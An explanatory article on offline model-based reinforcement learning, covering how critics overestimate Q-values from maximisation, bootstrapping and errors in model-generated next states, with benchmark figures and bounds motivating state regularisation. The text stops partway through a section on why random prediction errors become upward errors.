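# Overestimated Q-values from model-generated states, and how state regularisation limits them

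## Learning values from recorded and generated experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much numerical reward as possible. The program usually learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Many offline methods add to this experience by training a network to predict what would happen next, then learning from the generated states as well. Estimates of future reward at these states tend to be too high. State regularisation, one of several proposed ways to limit this error, blends each generated state with a recorded one.

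### States, actions and Q-values

When a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, the learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on, here the robot's body and the ground, is the environment. At each time step, the agent observes a state s, a list of numbers such as joint angles and velocities, and picks an action a, a set of forces to apply at the joints. The environment returns a reward r, a number that is higher the faster the robot moves forward, and a next state s′. The tuple (s, a, r, s′) is called a transition. A policy π is the rule that picks an action in each state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

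Most work on this subject uses the discounted return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so near rewards count for more than distant ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a robot that received a reward of 4 at every step for ever would have a return of 4 / (1 − 0.99) = 400.

The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A network that estimates it goes by the name of critic. Nobody has to wait for the robot to finish its walk to train one, because Q-values at neighbouring time steps constrain each other. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive the relation from the definition; for a single transition it gives the training rule

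Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The right-hand side is the Bellman target. Suppose the robot pushes off with its left leg, earns a reward of 4 and lands in s′, where the critic's current estimate for the policy's next action is 300. The target is 4 + 0.99 × 300 = 301, and training moves Q(s, a) towards 301. Using the critic's estimate in its training target is called bootstrapping. Only 4 of the 301 is observed. If the estimate at s′ is 50 too high, the target is 49.5 too high, and training passes the error back one step to Q(s, a).

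Many implementations compute the target with an older copy of the critic, so that the target does not shift at every update. The target must also account for why an episode ended. If the robot fell, there is no future reward and the target is r alone. If the recording reached a time limit, the robot could have kept walking, so the target should still bootstrap. *Minari*, a library of reinforcement-learning datasets (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), stores the two kinds of ending separately because confusing them biases the value estimates.

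A second network, the actor, represents the policy. Actor-critic algorithms alternate between policy evaluation, which moves the critic towards the Bellman targets for the current policy, and policy improvement, which changes the actor so that its actions have higher Q-values (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*). Policy improvement maximises over the critic's estimates, including their errors. The usual algorithm in this literature is soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness.

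### Learning from a fixed dataset

In the offline setting, the agent trains only on a fixed set of transitions collected by another policy, called the behaviour policy. Levine and colleagues give medical treatment as an example where this may be the only acceptable option. A partly trained policy cannot be allowed to treat patients, but hospitals have records of what physicians did and what followed. They also note that a policy must act differently from the recorded behaviour to improve on it, so the algorithm has to estimate the results of actions for which it has no direct evidence.

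For the robot, the problem starts in the Bellman target. Suppose the recordings come from a cautious controller that always takes short steps. The critic trains Q(s, a) only on recorded actions, but the target contains Q(s′, π(s′)), and the actor may by now choose a long lunge in s′. No recorded transition starts with that lunge, so training never compares its value with a reward, and the network's output there is extrapolation. An agent that could still interact would try the lunge, fall over, collect a low reward and correct the estimate. An offline agent can't make that correction. Policy improvement makes the problem worse because it steers the actor towards the actions with the highest estimates, including those that are too high by accident. According to Sims and colleagues, the Q-values usually keep growing through training while the policy's actual performance collapses.

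Unfamiliar states cause a related difficulty even for methods with no critic. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result on imitation learning, in which a policy trains on recorded states labelled with the correct action and errs on a fraction ε of them. Over an episode of H steps, the best available bound on its number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead the policy into states it was not trained on, where it keeps making mistakes. If the learner can collect labelled data in the states it reaches itself, the bound improves to Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, H²ε is 10 mistakes and Hε is 0.1.

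### Generating transitions with a learned model

Some methods handle an action missing from the data by forbidding it or lowering its estimated value. Model-based methods predict its consequences instead. This approach goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna (1990), which trained Q-values on real transitions and on one-step predictions from a learned model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces its development from Dyna to current methods. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced its modern form, MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), for agents that still interact with their environment. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to fixed datasets, and most offline model-based methods since then have the same basic structure.

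Training begins with a dynamics model, a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. It outputs a Gaussian distribution, given by an average and a spread for each predicted number, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible under its predictions. This is supervised learning, because every input has a recorded answer.

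In practice, researchers train an ensemble of several such networks. Janner and colleagues give each network its own resampling of the data. The spread that a single network predicts accounts for noise in the environment. Differences between the networks reflect a lack of data, because the networks agree where recordings are plentiful but each extrapolates in its own way where they are scarce. Without an ensemble, the actor will find and exploit the places where a single network's errors favour it.

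Ensemble sizes vary widely. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares 1, 3, 5 and 7 networks on four tasks. A single network gave worse policies than 3, 5 or 7, which performed about alike. Other recent methods train far more networks than they use at any one time. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) keeps a pool of 100 and draws a smaller active set from it to generate data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trains 128 and keeps those with the lowest prediction error on 1,000 held-out transitions.

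The algorithm then generates data. It draws a recorded state, say the robot in mid-stride, and lets the current actor choose an action. One network, picked at random from the ensemble, predicts the reward and the next state. The process repeats from the predicted state, with a new random pick of network each time, for k steps in total. The sequence is called a rollout, k is its horizon, and every state after the first is a generated (or virtual) state. From the second step onwards, the networks take predicted states as input, so errors build up. This is why k is kept small and rollouts start from recorded states in the middle of an episode.

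Janner and colleagues analysed how long a rollout should be. Let ε_π bound the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data, let ε_m be the model's error under the current policy, and let r_max be the largest possible reward. The true return is then at least the return under branched rollouts minus

2 r_max [ γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

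A longer rollout shrinks the first two terms and enlarges the third. Subtracting the bracket at k from the bracket at k + 1 shows that one more step improves the guarantee only while γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m. An earlier version of the bound lacked the model's error under the new policy and used a worst-case substitute, the error on the old data plus 2ε_π. That sum always exceeds γ^k ε_π, so the best horizon was zero, which means not using the model at all. Measurements showed that this worst case was far too pessimistic, because models trained on more data lost accuracy more slowly as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data. The bound covers only model error, not errors in the critic's own estimates.

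The algorithm stores the generated transitions in a separate buffer, then trains the critic and actor on batches that mix real and generated data in a fixed proportion, the real-data ratio. With a ratio of 0.05 and batches of 256 transitions, about 13 transitions in each batch are recorded and 243 are generated. The same Bellman rule applies to both kinds. After some updates, the algorithm generates new rollouts with the updated actor and repeats the process. In MBPO's original setting, the agent also keeps collecting real data and retraining the dynamics model. In offline learning the dataset is fixed, so researchers can train the dynamics model on all of it before policy learning begins. The pseudocode of *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), for example, starts with this pre-training. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*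 (2026) still describes a Gaussian ensemble with mixed data as the typical set-up.

### Why generate states at all

Model rollouts partly make up for outcomes missing from the recorded data. When the actor prefers an unrecorded action in a recorded state, the model predicts the reward and next state, which are used to estimate the action's Q-value. These predictions can be wrong because the network only approximates the real dynamics. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes two practical benefits in a setting where the agent still interacts with the environment. A model can generate many transitions from a limited set of recordings, and because the current policy picks the actions, the generated data are closer to that policy's behaviour than the recordings are.

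Yu and colleagues had a more ambitious reason for generating states. Recorded behaviour is usually mediocre, and the task of interest may differ from the recorded one, so a good policy may need to visit states that nobody recorded. They tested this on two simulated robots. In the first test, they took recordings of a cheetah-like robot learning to run and changed the rewards to favour jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,808.6 under the new rewards. Their method, MOPO, which follows the procedure above but subtracts a penalty where the model is uncertain, averaged 4,016.6. Plain MBPO, which has no penalty, reached 2,971.4, and the best method without a dynamics model reached 1,069.9. In the second test, a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO did only slightly better than the best recorded episode (2,530.9 against 2,311.9),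 and plain MBPO scored just 13.6. Training on generated states can therefore produce a policy much better than the recorded behaviour, but without safeguards it can also fail completely.

### The D4RL benchmark and the normalised score

Comparisons between offline methods mostly use D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets and simulators. Its locomotion tasks use three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d (the walking robot in the example above), and the running HalfCheetah. The simulator only scores the finished policy and plays no part in training.

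Each robot comes with several datasets of different quality. "Random" contains a million transitions from an untrained policy. Fu and colleagues created "medium" by training a policy with SAC, stopping early and recording a million transitions from the partially trained policy. "Medium-replay", which some papers call "mixed", contains everything the agent experienced before reaching that medium level. "Medium-expert" contains two million transitions, half from expert data and half from lower-quality data.

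Raw returns differ widely between robots, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A random policy scores 0, and the reference expert, an SAC agent trained with full interaction, scores 100. Scores above 100 are possible.

| Robot | Return that scores 100 | Transitions in medium-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,234.3 | 200,920 |
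| HalfCheetah | 12,135.0 | 101,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,592.3 | 100,930 |

The returns in this formula are undiscounted sums over an episode. A critic estimates discounted returns, so its Q-values cannot be compared directly with the scores.

Yu and colleagues ran plain MBPO on these datasets and compared its scores with those Fu and colleagues had published for SAC. Trained only on the recordings, SAC scored −4.3 on HalfCheetah medium, worse than acting at random, and 0.8 on Hopper medium. MBPO beat it on 11 of the 12 datasets, often by a wide margin (49.8 against 1.9 on Hopper medium-replay). But behaviour cloning, which simply copies the recorded actions, still beat MBPO on five of the 12, and MBPO's results varied greatly between training runs. Adding generated data clearly helped, but it was clearly not enough by itself to make the critic reliable.

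Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Behaviour cloning on Walker2d medium scores 6.6 in the comparison by Yu and colleagues and 70.9 in the one by Sims and colleagues, who used the later "v2" release of the datasets. Younis and colleagues still call D4RL the default benchmark, but point out that it depends on simulator software nobody maintains any more. They have rebuilt its navigation and manipulation datasets on current software and published their own separate locomotion datasets. The experts used for the locomotion datasets are stronger than D4RL's, by a factor of 1.34 on HalfCheetah and 1.49 on Walker2d, so a score of 100 on these datasets represents a higher return.

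## What overestimation bias is and how it is measured

A critic overestimates when it predicts more future reward than the policy goes on to collect. For a single state and action, the value error is

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Qπ(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate, and Qπ(s, a) is the true Q-value of the policy π. Nobody can look up the true value. Researchers therefore run the policy from N starting points, add up the discounted rewards to get a return Gᵢ for each, and average the differences:

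bias = (1/N) Σ [Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) − Gᵢ]

A critic has an overestimation bias when its Q-value is higher than the true value. For example, a robot that earns a reward of 4 at every step has a true value of 400 at γ = 0.99, so a critic that outputs 450 has a bias of 50.

The returns must come from the policy whose value the critic is estimating. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore compares Q with the true value of the greedy policy, which always picks the action with the highest estimate. If the current policy earns 200 and the critic outputs 300, the critic overestimates that policy's value by 100, even if the best possible policy would earn 400.

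### Critic loss, variance and reward error

Training reduces the critic loss, the average squared gap between Q(s, a) and its Bellman target. This loss is easy to record and needs no simulator, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the bias, as *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows. The expected gap between Q and its target, known as the Bellman error, equals the value error Δ(s, a) minus γ times the expected value error at the next step. Errors with the same sign at neighbouring steps therefore largely cancel. If every Q-value is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is only 100 − 99 = 1. A critic whose errors are randomly +1 or −1 also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, although its values are a hundred times more accurate.

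When data are missing, a critic's loss can be zero even though its values are too high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a small example in which an owner keeps or replaces an engine at low or high mileage. The data cover three of the four combinations of mileage and action. If the critic's value for the missing combination is 10 too high, the other three values can be 9.0, 8.2 and 7.4 too high and still fit the data perfectly.

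The same mismatch appears with simulated robots, where the critic with the lower Bellman error can be the less accurate one. The 2022 paper by Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics to evaluate an expert policy, using data from a noisier version of that expert. On HalfCheetah, at a noise level of 0.2, a method that minimises the Bellman error directly had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.70, and its values were off by 47 per cent of the average true value. A method that trains towards targets from a frozen copy of the critic had a Bellman error of 2,441.75, but its values were off by only 12 per cent.

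Variance is the spread of the errors around their average. A critic that is 50 too high in half of all states and 50 too low in the rest has no bias overall, but it has a large variance. Reward error is error in the rewards the critic trains on. If a dynamics model predicts a reward of 4.1 where the environment gives 4, a perfectly trained critic settles at 410, which is a bias of 10 against real returns. Variance and reward error can both cause bias, but measuring either one does not measure the bias.

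### Taking the highest of several noisy estimates

Q-learning, the simplest algorithm of this family, uses the highest estimated value at the next state in its target. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz pointed out in 1993 that taking the maximum creates a bias even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

If two actions both have a true value of 0, and the critic's estimate of each is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four equally likely combinations of estimates. The maximum estimate is +1 in three of them and −1 in the fourth, where both estimates are −1. The expected maximum is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, although the true value of the best action is 0.

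More actions usually make the bias larger. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. The bias can also occur when the errors are not independent. If they sum to zero across the m actions and their mean square is C, the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high.

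The bias is smaller when the actions' values clearly differ, because small errors then rarely change which estimate is highest. In the engine problem, the better action at high mileage has a value 0.231 higher than the other. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 produce a bias of 0.00001 at that mileage, while a standard deviation of 0.5 produces 0.18.

An actor-critic algorithm never computes this maximum explicitly, but its actor moves towards actions with higher estimates, which has a similar effect. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove this by comparing two small updates of the same actor. One follows the critic and gives the policy π_c. The other follows the true Q-function, which nobody has in practice, and gives π_t. On average over states,

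Q(s, π_c(s)) ≥ Q(s, π_t(s)) ≥ Qπ(s, π_t(s)) ≥ Qπ(s, π_c(s))

The first inequality holds because the update that follows the gradient of the critic's estimate raises that estimate at least as much as any other small update does. The last holds for the same reason, with the true value function in place of the critic's estimate. The middle one is an assumption that the critic's estimate for π_t is not too low on average. Together they imply that the critic's value for the updated actor is at least as high as the true value.

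The usual remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and read its value from another. If the two sets' errors are independent, the second set's error for the chosen action in the two-action example averages 0, so the bias disappears. In actor-critic training, Fujimoto and colleagues found the current critic and its older copy too similar for this to help much. They instead trained two critics and used the lower value in the target. In the example, the chosen estimate is +1 with probability 3/4, and the second critic's estimate of the same action is +1 with probability 1/2. The lower value is therefore +1 with probability 3/8, and its expectation is −0.25. They prefer this underestimation because the actor avoids undervalued actions, which keeps the error from spreading through the policy.

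### How bootstrapping magnifies the error

An error of 0.5 would matter little if it stayed where it arose. Suppose that every state offers two equally good actions, all rewards are 0, and the critic's estimates carry fresh errors of +1 or −1 at every update. Let b be the bias that the Q-values already have. Taking the maximum at the next state adds 0.5, and the target discounts the sum:

b ← γ (b + 0.5)

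With γ = 0.99 and b = 0 at the start, the bias becomes 0.495, then 0.985, then 1.470. It approaches the limit where b = γ(b + 0.5), which gives b = 0.5γ / (1 − γ) = 49.5. It is halfway there after 69 rounds. With γ = 0.9 the limit is 4.5, and with γ = 0.999 it is 499.5.

More generally, a target error of d that recurs at every step produces a value error of d / (1 − γ), a hundredfold increase at γ = 0.99. In this example d is 0.495. Fujimoto et al. (2022) prove that the value error at a state-action pair is exactly 1 / (1 − γ) times the average Bellman error over the pairs the policy visits from there on, with nearer pairs weighted more heavily. Positive and negative errors offset each other, but maximisation is damaging because its errors are mostly positive.

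A bias of 49.5 on every action in every state would be harmless because it would not change the ranking of the actions. In practice the bias varies between states and actions, and van Hasselt and colleagues argue that bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about which states are better. They tested DQN, a deep Q-learning algorithm, on Atari video games. In two games where its overestimation became extreme, its scores dropped when the overestimation began.

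### Why interaction corrects the error and fixed data do not

The main difference between online and offline agents is that an online agent tries the actions it overrates, while an offline agent cannot. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2021) describes the online case as optimistic exploration followed by correction.

Offline, the critic's error for the lunge can also persist from one update to the next, unlike the errors in the two-action example, which were random and changed at every update. Using the lower of two critics' estimates gives only partial protection, since both critics train on the same recordings and can both overestimate the same lunge.

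The error can also grow without limit. Neural networks are smooth, so raising Q(s, a) tends to raise the values of similar states and actions, possibly including the Q(s′, a′) in its own target. If each unit added to Q(s, a) raises Q(s′, a′) by more than 1/γ units, each round of training adds more than the one before, and the estimate does not settle at a value like 49.5. Gulcehre and colleagues prove that training can diverge in this way and expect the problem to be worse with small datasets, where more actions are unfamiliar.

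More data does not reliably fix the problem, however. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment that trained SAC on fixed HalfCheetah datasets of different sizes. The return first improved and then fell sharply during training, and the larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall. They conclude that the problem differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises a small sample.

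Generated data fall between the two cases. If the dynamics model correctly predicts that the lunge ends in a fall, the critic's estimate drops. But the model learned from the same recordings as the critic, and where the model's prediction is wrong, generating the transition a thousand times repeats roughly the same mistake.

### Three ways to measure the bias

The most direct way to measure overestimation is to compare Q-values with Monte Carlo returns, the discounted sums of reward from actual runs. In their 2018 experiments, Fujimoto and colleagues averaged the critic's values over 10,000 states and compared the result with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes started from states in the agent's stored experience. DDPG, an earlier actor-critic algorithm, clearly overestimated on both Hopper and Walker2d. During training, van Hasselt and colleagues repeatedly averaged the highest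 Q-value in each state over 125,000 steps of play. Their reference returns come from the final policy, so the comparison is valid only at the end of each training curve.

*Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), which proposed state regularisation, defines estimation bias as the difference between Q-function values and average actual returns. It measures this bias on test tasks that differ from the training tasks, including one where a walking robot has body masses that did not occur in training. Its bias curves compare different strengths of regularisation.

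A simpler method tracks the mean Q-value on dataset states. It needs no simulator, so it works even where nobody can safely run the policy. But it provides no true value to compare the mean with, so a rise from 300 to 350 may reflect a better policy, a larger bias or both. The mean is clear evidence of overestimation only when it exceeds r_max / (1 − γ), the highest Q-value possible when r_max is the largest reward per step. With γ = 0.99, for example, a mean of 10,000 must be wrong for a robot that earns at most 4 per step.

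The third method uses the benchmark score to get a tighter reference. A normalised score of 100 on Walker2d corresponds to a return of 4,592.3 over an episode of up to 1,000 steps, or about 4.59 per step. If the reference expert earns reward evenly and γ = 0.99, its discounted value at the start of the episode is about 459. The same calculation gives about 323 for Hopper and 1,214 for HalfCheetah. Mean Q-values in the thousands on Walker2d would be far above the expert's discounted value. Smaller errors can go unnoticed, because a critic that outputs 459 for a policy scoring 50 is about twice too high but still looks plausible. The reference is also not an upper bound, because policies can score above 100.

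### Errors in the measurement itself

The simplest measurement error comes from ignoring discounting. A robot that earns 4 per step for 1,000 steps has an undiscounted return of 4,000, which is what benchmark scores use, and a discounted return of 400. A critic that outputs 450 is 50 too high, but it seems to underestimate heavily when compared with 4,000.

SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy, creates a subtler mismatch. The critic includes future bonuses in its estimates, but a return computed from rewards alone leaves them out. With γ = 0.99, a bonus averaging 0.1 per step adds 0.1γ / (1 − γ) = 9.9 to an accurate Q-value, which then looks like overestimation. With continuous actions the bonus can be negative, making an accurate critic's estimates look too low. Kim and colleagues train with SAC, but their definition of the bias alone does not specify how to treat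 the bonus or the discounting.

Time limits cut off future rewards that the critic rightly includes. If the robot is 100 steps from the limit, its observed discounted return is about 254, while the true value is still 400. A perfect critic therefore appears to overestimate by 146 in that state, and by about 40 on average over a 1,000-step episode. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out the last few hundred states of each truncated episode or by running the evaluation past the limit.

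The measured bias also depends on which states and actions are used. A critic may be accurate for recorded actions but far too high for the actions the current policy prefers, so averaging Q(s, a) over recorded actions can miss the bias that maximisation creates. Averaging over dataset states also leaves out states that only the new policy or the dynamics model reaches. Large errors of opposite sign can cancel in any average. Some studies therefore report the absolute error, but this does not show whether the critic is too high or too low. In the test tasks of Kim and colleagues, a bias measured on an unseen body mass combines the effect of generated states with the critic's difficulty in handling a new task.

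## How a wrongly predicted next state distorts the Q-function

A dynamics model can get a generated transition wrong in two places, the reward and the next state, and the two mistakes enter the Bellman target differently. Write V(s) for Q(s, π(s)), the critic's value for the action the policy would take in s. Suppose the environment would have returned r and s′, and the model predicts r̂ and ŝ′ instead. The generated target then differs from the correct one by

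(r̂ − r) + γ [V(ŝ′) − V(s′)]

The error in the Q-target has two parts, the reward error and the next-state error. The next-state error depends on the critic as well as the model, because it measures how much the critic's value changes between the true next state s′ and the predicted one. Both targets use the same critic, so this difference leaves out any error the critic already makes at s′.

### Steep and flat critics

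A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. A large L means a steep function. If V has a Lipschitz constant L, the next-state part obeys

|γ [V(ŝ′) − V(s′)]| ≤ γ L ‖ŝ′ − s′‖

where ‖ŝ′ − s′‖ is the distance between the predicted and the true next state.

In the walking robot example, the true reward is 4 and the true next state is worth 300, so the correct target is 301. The model predicts a reward of 4.1 and a next state at a distance of 0.1 from the true one. With L = 200, the predicted state may be worth up to 320, and the target may be as high as 4.1 + 0.99 × 320 = 320.9. The reward then accounts for 0.1 of the 19.9 error, and the next state for 19.8. With a nearly flat critic, L = 0.5, the same next-state error moves the target by at most 0.05, which is half the reward error.

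In walking tasks, the critic's values change sharply between similar states because episodes end when the robot falls. If the true next state is just past the point of falling and the predicted one is just short of it, the correct target is only the reward, say 4, while the target computed from the predicted state may still be about 300. This gap can remain however small the prediction error is, so no finite Lipschitz constant L can bound it in terms of that error.

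A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it damages the critic. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) tested MBPO on a simulated humanoid with several kinds of dynamics model. A single deterministic network and an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks had similar mean squared errors, but the ensemble's targets were much closer to the correct ones, and the critic trained on them had a much smaller Lipschitz constant. The paper's explanation is that the ensemble scatters its predictions over a neighbourhood, so the critic has to learn similar values across it.

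One experiment replaced the ensemble with a single deterministic network and added a penalty on how much the critic's value could change within a distance of 0.1 of a state. This matched or beat the ensemble on all five robots tested, and on the humanoid it reached the same final performance with about 60 per cent of the interaction. However, a very flat critic cannot represent the true values. A second experiment, on a pendulum-balancing task, capped the critic's Lipschitz constant at different levels. Raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 sharply reduced the critic's error in fitting its own targets. Higher caps brought larger next-state errors, and the best policies came from caps between 1,000 and 4,000.

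### How the error grows along a rollout

From the second step of a rollout, the model starts from its own prediction. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, work out how far a rollout can drift from the path the same policy would take in the real environment. Let ε_dyn be the model's largest next-state error at any state and action, and let L_f, L_r and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics, the true reward and the policy. If the two paths are a distance e_t apart after t steps, the policy also chooses different actions on them, up to L_π e_t apart. The dynamics stretch both differences by at most L_f, and the model then adds a fresh error:

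e_{t+1} ≤ c e_t + ε_dyn, with c = L_f (1 + L_π)

If c is 0.5, the gap never exceeds 2ε_dyn. If c is 1, it can reach 10ε_dyn after ten steps. If c is 1.5, it can reach 13ε_dyn after five steps and 113ε_dyn after ten.

Adding up the discounted reward differences along the two paths gives a bound on the return. With J for the policy's true discounted return, Ĵ for its return under the learned model and reward, and ε_rew for the largest reward error,

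|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γ L_r (1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [(1 − γ)(1 − γc)]

The second term comes from the one-step bound γ L ε_dyn. Under these assumptions, the policy's true value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_r (1 + L_π) / (1 − γc). Substituting this for L, and multiplying by 1 / (1 − γ) because the error recurs at every step, gives the second term.

The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and γc < 1. At γ = 0.99, c must stay below about 1.01, and a robot that has to balance will often violate this condition because a slight lean grows into a fall. Timor and colleagues leave the case γc ≥ 1 open. The bound concerns the returns of a fixed policy, so it does not cover a trained critic that is steeper than the true value function.

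The bound held on all 525 small test problems, whose constants were known. It was usually very loose, about 65 times the actual gap at the median, but on a few problems the actual gap came within 0.1 per cent of it. The formula shows which quantities matter and how they combine, but it is a poor estimate of the error in any particular case.

### When reward errors matter as much

Kim and colleagues justify state regularisation by stating that reward errors have "minimal impact" on the Q-function, while next-state errors contribute significantly to overestimation. Bounded rewards support this for a single target. If rewards lie between 0 and 4 and the discount factor is 0.99, a wrong reward can move the target by at most 4. A wrong next state can move it by up to 0.99 × 400 = 396, even if the critic's values stay within the possible range of 0 to 400.

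Over many steps, however, reward errors accumulate like any other error that recurs in the target. *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for learning a reward function from human preferences, proves that if the learned reward is wrong by δ on average over the states and actions the policy visits, the Q-values are wrong by at most δ / (1 − γ) on average. With γ = 0.99, a reward that is always 4 too high adds 400 to the Q-values, as much as the largest possible next-state error.

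The bound of Timor and colleagues shows how the balance depends on the task. Take γ = 0.99 and L_π = 1.

| L_r | L_f | Weight on reward error | Weight on next-state error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 100 | 95 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 100 | 952 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 19,800 |

Each weight is the most that one unit of that error can add to the gap in returns. Next-state errors dominate when the reward changes quickly with the state or when the dynamics let small differences persist. In the first row, the two errors have about equal weights.

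Rewards may also be easier to learn than next states. In a synthetic environment, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data cut the mean squared reward error by a factor of 9.1 and the next-state error by a factor of only 1.3. They relate this difference to output size, since a next state consists of many numbers and a reward is only one. But on 30 linear control problems from the same paper, the two errors fell at almost the same rate, so the advantage is not general.

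Reward errors can even dominate in practice, as a failure of MBPO shows. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) studied tasks on which MBPO did no better than a random policy. The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots with rewards between 0 and 1. The rollouts were one step long, so errors could not compound. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the model predicted rewards close to zero although the real ones were well above it. Generated transitions made up 95 per cent of each batch, so the critic's values ended up far too low.

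They traced the fault to the model's training loss, which adds together the errors in the next state and the reward. The two have different scales, and the next-state errors dominated. Rescaling each output separately brought the reward error close to zero, the Q-values rose, and the policy began to improve. It still trailed plain SAC until they also made the network predict the next state directly instead of the change from the current one. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had failed. The agent in these experiments could still interact with its environment, and its Q-values were too low, not too high. So the claim by Kim and colleagues is plausible where the critic is steep and the reward model is accurate, but it may not hold in a new task.

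### Values of states that do not exist

The Lipschitz bound compares two states that the critic values consistently. A model can also predict a state that the environment never produces, such as a robot with one foot inside the floor. Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020), in *Hallucinating Value*, call these hallucinated states. No real transition starts from one, so the critic's value for such a state depends on the network's initialisation and how it generalises from other states. Their hallucinated value hypothesis is that updating the values of real states towards the values of simulated states impedes learning.

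Jafferjee and colleagues built a test called Borderworld, a 42 × 42 grid with a goal in the middle and a border of cells that the agent cannot enter. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. A network that has learned that "west" lowers the x-coordinate by one would probably predict the same beside the border, where the real agent stays put. They therefore gave the agent a model that was perfect except for this error, and started all values at 1.

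With γ = 0.99, the generated target for walking into the border is 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. A cell 20 moves from the goal has a true value of 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83, so the agent prefers to walk into the border. When it does, it stays where it is and the estimate falls a little, but the next generated update raises the estimate again.

One experiment compared several versions of Dyna over 250,000 steps and 30 runs. Three versions updated real states towards simulated ones. They collected some reward early on and then stopped improving, and after 100,000 steps the cells along the border had high values. Q-learning without a model did not fail this way, so the model-generated updates were responsible. In the version closest to MBPO, which uses one-step updates from a forward model, the border values had begun to fall because this version also updates the simulated states themselves, but they fell too slowly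 to help.

The two versions that did well use a predecessor model, which runs backwards. Given a recorded state s_t and an action a, it predicts a previous state ŝ and the reward r̂ on the way to s_t. The update is

Q(ŝ, a) ← r̂ + γ max Q(s_t, ·)

When the model predicts predecessor states, the value in the target belongs to a real state. If the predicted predecessor ŝ does not exist, the update gives a wrong value to a state the agent will never visit. The proposed algorithm, Multi-step Predecessor Dyna, predicts several steps back and adds up the predicted rewards, but still takes its final value from s_t. It collected more reward than Q-learning on Borderworld.

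The evidence from ordinary benchmarks is weaker. Jafferjee and colleagues used three simple control tasks, Catcher, Puddle World and Cartpole, with learned network models and random initial values. In their first experiments, the three versions that update towards simulated states did worse than Q-learning on all three tasks. In an extended set with a model pretrained on 100,000 transitions, they did worse on Catcher and Puddle World, but two of the three beat Q-learning on Cartpole. The multi-step predecessor version was the best on all three tasks. Letting the model keep learning during training narrowed some gaps but did not change the general pattern.

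When several previous states lead to the same state by the same action, a backward model that outputs a single prediction cannot represent them all. Multi-step updates also add up rewards from actions that the current policy might not take. When Jafferjee and colleagues discarded all paths containing such actions on Borderworld, the multi-step version made far fewer updates and performed worse than the one-step version.

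In those experiments the agent could interact with the environment. In offline learning it cannot, so no real transition will ever correct the value of a hallucinated state, or of a physically possible state that is missing from the recordings. Similar errors can occur even with a perfect model if training uses a state's value without ever updating it.

### Why random errors become upward errors

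Errors in the predicted next state raise Q-values because the policy favours actions whose predicted outcomes are too good, just as it favours actions that a noisy critic overrates. On its own, a wrong next state is as likely to look worse than the true one as better.

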